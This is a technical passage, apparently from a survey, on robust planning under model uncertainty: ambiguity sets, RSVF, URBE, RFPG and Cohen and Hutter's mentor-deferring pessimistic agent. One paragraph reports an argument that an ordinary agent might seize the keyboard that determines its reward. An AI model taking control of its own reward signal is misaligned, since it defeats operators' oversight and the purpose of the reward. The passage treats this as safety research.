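At α = 0.77, the adversary can raise the probability of the bad world to 0.7/0.77 = 10/11. This puts p at 1/11, where the Bayes-optimal agent also becomes indifferent.

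### Building the set from data

Most agents have to construct their ambiguity set from observations. For each state and action, a common choice is the set of next-state distributions within a distance ψ of the estimated one, where the distance is the sum of the absolute differences in probability. The adversary can move a total probability of up to ψ/2 from the best next states to the worst. For example, if next states worth 0, 5 and 10 have probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the expected value is 6.5. With ψ = 0.4, the adversary moves 0.2 from the best state to the worst, which lowers the expected value to 4.5.

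A distribution-free set uses no prior. Russel and Petrik, in *Beyond Confidence Regions* (2019), compare their own methods with the standard version, which sets

ψ = √( (2/n) · ln(S·A·2ˢ/δ) )

for n observations of the action in that state, S states, A actions and an allowed chance of failure δ. The factor 2ˢ makes these sets very large. With 20 states, four actions and 95% confidence, ψ is still 0.65 after 100 observations of each action in each state. After ten observations it is above 2, the greatest possible distance, so the set contains every distribution and the data have ruled out nothing.

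If the agent has a belief, it can use a Bayesian credible set instead. The planner draws models from the belief, measures how far each model's transition probabilities are from the mean, and picks the smallest radius ψ that leaves out at most a fraction δ/(S·A) of the samples. Dividing δ by S·A keeps the total chance of failure below δ, but it also makes the calculation depend on rare samples. With 80 state-action pairs and δ = 0.05, on average fewer than one of the 1,000 samples that Russel and Petrik draw would fall outside the set.

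Russel and Petrik argue that even the credible set is larger than necessary, because it protects every policy at once while the agent follows only one. Suppose an action has led to three states 3, 2 and 5 times respectively, the prior was uniform, and only the first state has any value. The agent needs a cautious estimate of just the first state's probability. The posterior mean is about 0.31, and with 90% confidence the true probability is above 0.15. A 90% credible set has to allow for errors in all three probabilities in both directions, so it gives a lower estimate.

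In larger problems, the planner does not know the value of each next state in advance, because those values depend on the set it is trying to build. The RSVF algorithm therefore starts with guessed values. It builds a small set that is safe for them, solves the robust problem, and adds the resulting values to its list. It then rebuilds the set and repeats until the set is safe for the latest values. RSVF may never stop by itself, so the implementation switches to credible sets after 100 rounds.

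In *Tight Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs*, Russel and Petrik (2018) measured the gap between the return each method guaranteed and the best return in the true model. On a river-swimming problem with an uninformative prior, credible sets were only slightly better than distribution-free ones, while RSVF was clearly better than both. On an invasive-species control problem with an informative prior, credible sets improved somewhat on the very conservative distribution-free sets, and RSVF was almost twice as tight as credible sets.

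These figures measure the guaranteed return, not the policy's actual return, so they do not show that the agent would have earned more. None of the robust methods' guarantees ever exceeded the policy's actual return, although a 95% guarantee can do so up to 5% of the time, so even RSVF was too cautious. Russel and Petrik attribute this to its approximate sets, the division of δ among all state-action pairs, and rectangularity.

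### Learning while staying robust

These methods work with a fixed dataset and one unchanging model. Derman and colleagues instead consider an agent that keeps learning in an environment that can change. Their method, URBE, updates the centre of each set after every episode. It adds random noise to each action's robust value before choosing one, with a larger spread where the agent is more uncertain, so the agent sometimes tries actions that a purely robust agent would never take.

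In a small test, one action always gave a reward of 0.14, while the others gave a reward of 1 with a probability that changed over time, from 0.001 to 0.8, then 0.1 and finally 0.9. The robust agent always chose the certain 0.14. URBE earned more than both this agent and one that explored similarly but without robustness.

For larger problems, Derman and colleagues combined the idea with a neural network. They tested it on a simulated Mars rover that had to cross a grid, where each step towards the goal could end the attempt. The purely robust agent never reached the goal, even when the chance of failure was only 0.5% per step. The new agent usually did, and it coped better with higher failure rates than the agent without robustness. But this version keeps its ambiguity set fixed, so the improvement comes from exploration, not from adapting the set to the data. It also violates several assumptions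 behind the uncertainty estimate, as they acknowledge.

### Thousands of models, one of them true

Some recent work drops rectangularity and plans for a long list of models, one of which is true throughout. *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (Galesloot, Andriushchenko et al., 2025) does this for POMDPs, where the physical state is also only partly observable. In its introductory example, a robot must get past an obstacle whose position it does not know. The robust policy uses two memory states to work out where the obstacle is, and has at most a 2% chance of hitting it in any model. That memory would be useless if an adversary could move the obstacle at every step.

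RFPG alternates between finding the model in which the current policy does worst and improving the policy on that model for ten steps. A verification program finds the worst model without checking every model separately, because many models share the same transitions and rewards in most states. Improving the policy on one model can make it worse on another, so the algorithm keeps the best policy it has found so far.

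The table compares worst-case performance over the full list of models, with RFPG's result set to 1. "Single-model" means the most robust policy among those optimised for a single model, and "average" means planning with a uniform belief. For these two, the table shows the better result from two solvers. The solvers couldn't handle the full lists, so they planned with ten randomly chosen models. The last column shows RFPG's result with the same restriction.

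| Problem | Models | Single-model | Average | RFPG, ten models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles, small | 81 | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Network | 140 | 1.04 | 1.07 | 1.02 |
| Avoid | 1,600 | 0.18 | 1.10 | 1.23 |
| Rover | about 6,000 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Obstacles, large | about 12,000 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| DPM | about 131,000 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.91 |

On the three longest lists, RFPG was clearly best when it could use all the models. With only ten models, it was usually only slightly better than planning for the average, so much of its advantage came from handling more models. On two of the shorter lists, planning for the average gave a better worst case than RFPG. RFPG is not guaranteed to find the best policy, and every method was limited to an hour.

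*Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the same definition of the worst case but uses deep reinforcement learning to find policies with limited memory.

### An agent that defers to a mentor

A robust agent rarely tries anything new, so it may never find out that a risky action is good. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, let the agent learn from a mentor, such as a human or a policy already known to be safe. They want the agent to avoid disasters that its designers did not think of and could not have described.

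The agent ranks its models by probability and takes the most probable ones until their total exceeds a fraction β. It then finds the policy with the best worst case over these models. Before acting, it decides whether to let the mentor choose:

1. Draw a model of the environment and a model of the mentor from the agent's beliefs.
2. Calculate the mentor's value in that environment.
3. Hand over the choice if this value exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, or if the worst-case value is zero.

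Cohen and Hutter scale values to lie between 0 and 1, so playing safe in the two-world example is worth 0.5. At p = 0.3, the agent plays safe whatever β is. Suppose the agent is certain that the mentor would take the risky action. With probability 0.3, the agent draws the good world, where the mentor's value is 1, which is 0.5 more than the value of playing safe. If the random amount is uniform between 0 and 2, it is below this difference a quarter of the time, so the agent defers on 7.5% of steps. Once the mentor's risky action has succeeded, the agent knows that the world is good and takes the action itself.

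They prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of deferring falls to zero. They also prove a safety theorem: with high probability, the agent will not be the first to cause a given event, although the mentor might be. The theorem covers any event that has never happened before, provided a program can recognise it within certain limits on time and memory.

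The proof uses a second model that matches the true one until E happens and then gives no reward from that point on. Before E happens, both models predict the same observations, so no evidence can distinguish them. If the agent always includes the second model in its set, any policy that immediately causes E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then chooses something else or defers.

The probability that this works for the agent's whole lifetime is at least

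1 − (1 − β)/w,

where w is the initial probability of the second model. If w is one in a million, a 95% guarantee requires β to be at least 0.99999995. An initial period in which the mentor makes all the decisions can help by raising the probability of both models.

The theorem applies equally to harmful and beneficial events, so the agent is just as reluctant to cause an unprecedented beneficial event as an unprecedented harmful one. It can still improve on the mentor by repeating familiar actions. If the mentor chooses with equal probability between an action that gives a reward of 1 and one that gives 0.5, the agent learns to take the better action more than half the time, however high β is.

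Cohen and Hutter also offer an informal argument about agents that might seize control of their own reward. Suppose an agent cannot tell whether its reward depends on its operators' satisfaction or on a number typed at a keyboard. An ordinary Bayesian agent might take over the keyboard to find out, but a sufficiently pessimistic one would not, because doing so would earn little if the reward depends on the operators' satisfaction. They stress that this argument is not conclusive.

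The agent can be computed only for very simple sets of models, and the true model must be in the set. The performance results hold only in the limit, with no bound on how long the agent takes to match the mentor.

Ranking models by probability also differs from averaging over the worst fraction of the belief. An agent with β = 0.95 may leave out a disastrous model that has 4% probability, whereas conditional value at risk counts that model first. The agent would include it only if β were closer to 1.

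### When the belief or the set is wrong

A lower bound from sampled models holds on average over the belief, while a robust value holds for every model in the set. For example, at p = 0.6, always taking the risky action has a lower bound of 6, but its value in the bad world may be lower. Always playing safe has a robust value of 5, so it is guaranteed at least 5 in both worlds.

The average changes in proportion to the error in the prior. If the good world comes up 10% of the time instead of 60%, the risky policy earns 1 on average instead of 6. Whenever returns lie between 0 and c, the error in the average is at most c times the probability that the prior assigned to the wrong models, which here is 10 × 0.5 = 5. The robust value stays at 5 because the guarantee does not depend on p.

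The robust guarantee can fail if the ambiguity set leaves out the true model. If the safe action gives a reward of only 0.2 in a third world outside the set, the robust agent gets a total of 2 there instead of the guaranteed 5, however unlikely that world seemed. Leaving a rare world out of an average, by contrast, would change the average only slightly. A larger set protects against more such worlds but lowers the guaranteed value, possibly until every policy has the same guarantee.

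Sampling is less reliable for robust planning than for estimating averages, because the sample may omit the worst world. Suppose the bad world has a probability of 5% and the agent protects itself against every world in a sample of ten. The sample misses the bad world 60% of the time, and the agent then takes the risky action forever. To include the bad world with 95% confidence, the agent needs 59 samples, or 299 if that world's probability is 1%.

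A credible set can fail because it depends on the prior and because it leaves out some models. Its 95% guarantee means that, given the data, the agent assigns at least 95% probability to earning at least the guaranteed return. A distribution-free guarantee instead treats the true model as fixed and holds with at least 95% probability over the datasets that model could produce, whatever the prior. RSVF cannot give a distribution-free guarantee, so its tighter bounds are only as reliable as the agent's beliefs.
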